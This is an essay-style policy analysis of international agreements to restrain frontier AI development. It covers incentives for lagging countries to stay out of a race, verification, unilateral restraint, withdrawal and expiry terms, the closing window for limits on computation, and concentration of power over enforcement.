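A country that is behind might stay out of the race if it expected to do well without entering. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty takes this approach by promising the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that don't build the bomb. MIRI's draft would let members own AI chips under supervision. Plan A would let everyone use the new models and give other countries data centres and a share of the wealth.

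The benefits the leader must offer the laggard not to race depend on whether the leader can see what the laggard is doing. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the laggard, its chance of winning is 20 percent, and the downsides of racing, including the added danger, amount to 10. Racing is then worth (0.2 × 100) − 10, or 10. If the leader can detect racing and withdraw the benefits, it has to offer only a little more than 10.

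Without verification, the laggard can accept the benefits and race in secret, and it keeps the benefits if it loses the race. With benefits worth S, secret racing is worth (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × S) − 10, while staying out is worth S. Staying out is better only if S is more than 50.

| Laggard's chance of winning | Cost of racing | Benefits needed with verification | Benefits needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
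| 20% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 20% | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 40% | 10 | 30 | 75 |

Sharing can work without verification if the side that is behind is unlikely to win or if racing is expensive. It is more promising with a middle-sized country than with China.

What the leader shares also matters. Access to finished models that run in supervised data centres benefits the laggard without teaching it much about how to build them. Sharing training methods also improves the laggard's chances of winning, so the leader could make its rival more dangerous. In the example, if those chances double, the laggard needs compensation of 75 instead of 50 to stay out.

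The calculation also depends on the leader continuing to share after it has won. A country with superintelligence might no longer care what it promised, and a laggard that expects this will put little value on the offer.

### Promises by the leader alone

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest are concerned that China or another rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. They ask how the United States could convince others that it wouldn't use such power to threaten their survival. This kind of restraint limits what a country does with its AI but doesn't slow development.

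The simplest option is for a country to make a public promise, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems. First, the gains from breaking the promise might be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter it, and a penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Second, leaders change their minds or are replaced, so a rival that trusts the present government may not trust the next one. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit them.

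Stronger measures would make an attack difficult, not just embarrassing. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. A rival would still have to verify that the US military used only those systems.

The United States probably can't fully reassure its rivals, but it may not need to. Rivals don't know whether AI can give a country overwhelming power, whether the United States will get that power, or how it would behave if it did, so a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent a war. There is some precedent, since the United States at times designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning. Promises meant to reassure rivals address the hostility and fear that can drive a race, but they don't stop a rival from catching up and may not persuade it to take more care.

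The leader could also show restraint by slowing down first, as Lifland proposes. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country sees a 50 percent chance of extinction if it rushes to superintelligence, a 60 percent chance if its rival gets there first, and a 10 percent chance if neither rushes. The country has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may well be too much. In a trust dilemma like this, a government that keeps insisting its rival will cheat may help start the race. But a slowdown is a useful signal only if the rival also believes in the danger. Otherwise it just gives the rival more time.

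### How an agreement ends

Countries are hard to persuade to sign an agreement they can never leave, but the agreement won't hold if leaving is too easy. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the treaty could end. Their exit provisions mainly covered what would happen if a country wanted to leave early.

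Finke considers several ways to decide when to raise a limit on training computation. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when the date arrives. Developers who are confident that governments won't renew the agreement can also spend its last months preparing to race, much as the Soviet Union prepared to resume nuclear testing. A panel of experts could judge the actual danger, but governments might disagree with it and resent the loss of control. If the agreement instead set written conditions for raising the limit, companies would work hard to meet them, whether or not they had dealt with the danger behind them. Others might try to keep the limits after they were no longer needed.

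Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would stay in place for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for safe development. This is reasonable, because nobody can write good conditions yet. But governments would sign without knowing what conditions they would later have to meet, and the hardest negotiation would come just as everybody was preparing for the limits to change. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would at least reduce the reward for preparing.

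Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound when the outsider began training. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement. In a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cites, 72 percent have longer notice periods.

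MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing country must hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. These terms protect the other members far better if one of them wants to leave to race. But a government that wants to race is unlikely to give up its chips first. It would be more tempted to cheat in secret or walk out, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke's shorter period makes honest withdrawal more attractive but gives the remaining members less time to respond. If inspectors could reliably detect outsiders' data centres in advance, a longer period would probably be better.

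The designs also differ on how long restraint can last. MIRI's draft has no end date. Astral Codex Ten argues that an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because treaties tend to fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Small hidden programmes also become more dangerous as hardware and algorithms improve. A developer that expects an agreement to collapse has reason to prepare for a race, so a shorter agreement that governments intend to keep might restrain developers more than a permanent one that nobody expects to last.

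### Whether governments can wait

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that if governments postpone all this until the danger is clearer, they may no longer be able to restrain AI at all. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Four are reversible, such as countries refusing inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of AI chips to places where nobody can track them. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

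The central problem is that inspectors can detect the training of a model more easily than its use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch almost every AI chip to make sure nobody is using it. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because no country can prove that it kept no copy. The leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

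Nobody knows how long a limit on computation would remain effective. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that now needs 100 times the limit in MIRI's draft would fit within it in about 14 months to four years. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing models didn't obviously help much to create superintelligence, but that is harder to maintain now that AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors.

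Barnett concludes that governments should act soon to preserve the option of restraint, even if they don't yet want to use it. This is persuasive for inexpensive measures such as tracking chips, which would help with almost any later agreement. It is less persuasive as an argument for an immediate halt, since a hasty agreement with poor verification could use up the political support for a better one. Telling governments that their last chance is near also carries some danger, because a government that believes it but doesn't expect an agreement may decide to build as much as possible before anyone can stop it.

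### Who controls the brakes

Carlsmith's main worry about the infrastructure for restraining AI is that it could give someone too much power. A domestic regulator can stay separate from the companies it oversees, but no neutral body has the standing to oversee countries this way. Governments might then merge their AI programmes into one project, or a single country might enforce the rules through military dominance. In either case, whoever decided what others could build might also control the most powerful AI.

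Effective limits on research would make this worse. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance that would soon become "extremely scary in itself". Restraint could also cause democratic countries to lose their lead over authoritarian ones, which might then use AI to make their power permanent.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China could amend the terms between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The two governments would also choose who else joined the council and hold vetoes over the technical body that sets the limits. Other countries would hand over a good deal of control and could face military action if they built AI on their own.

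Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They argue that a halt would give governments time to set up something better. Carlsmith accepts that restraint might help preserve checks and balances, but doubts that a measure designed to control AI will automatically restrain the people who control it. He suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies, publishing more of what they do, and setting an expiry date for their powers.

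A country that expects an agreement to leave it permanently under someone else's control has a strong reason to stay outside and build its own AI, or to join and cheat. Expiry dates and shared oversight would weaken these incentives, though each makes the agreement a little easier to escape or obstruct.
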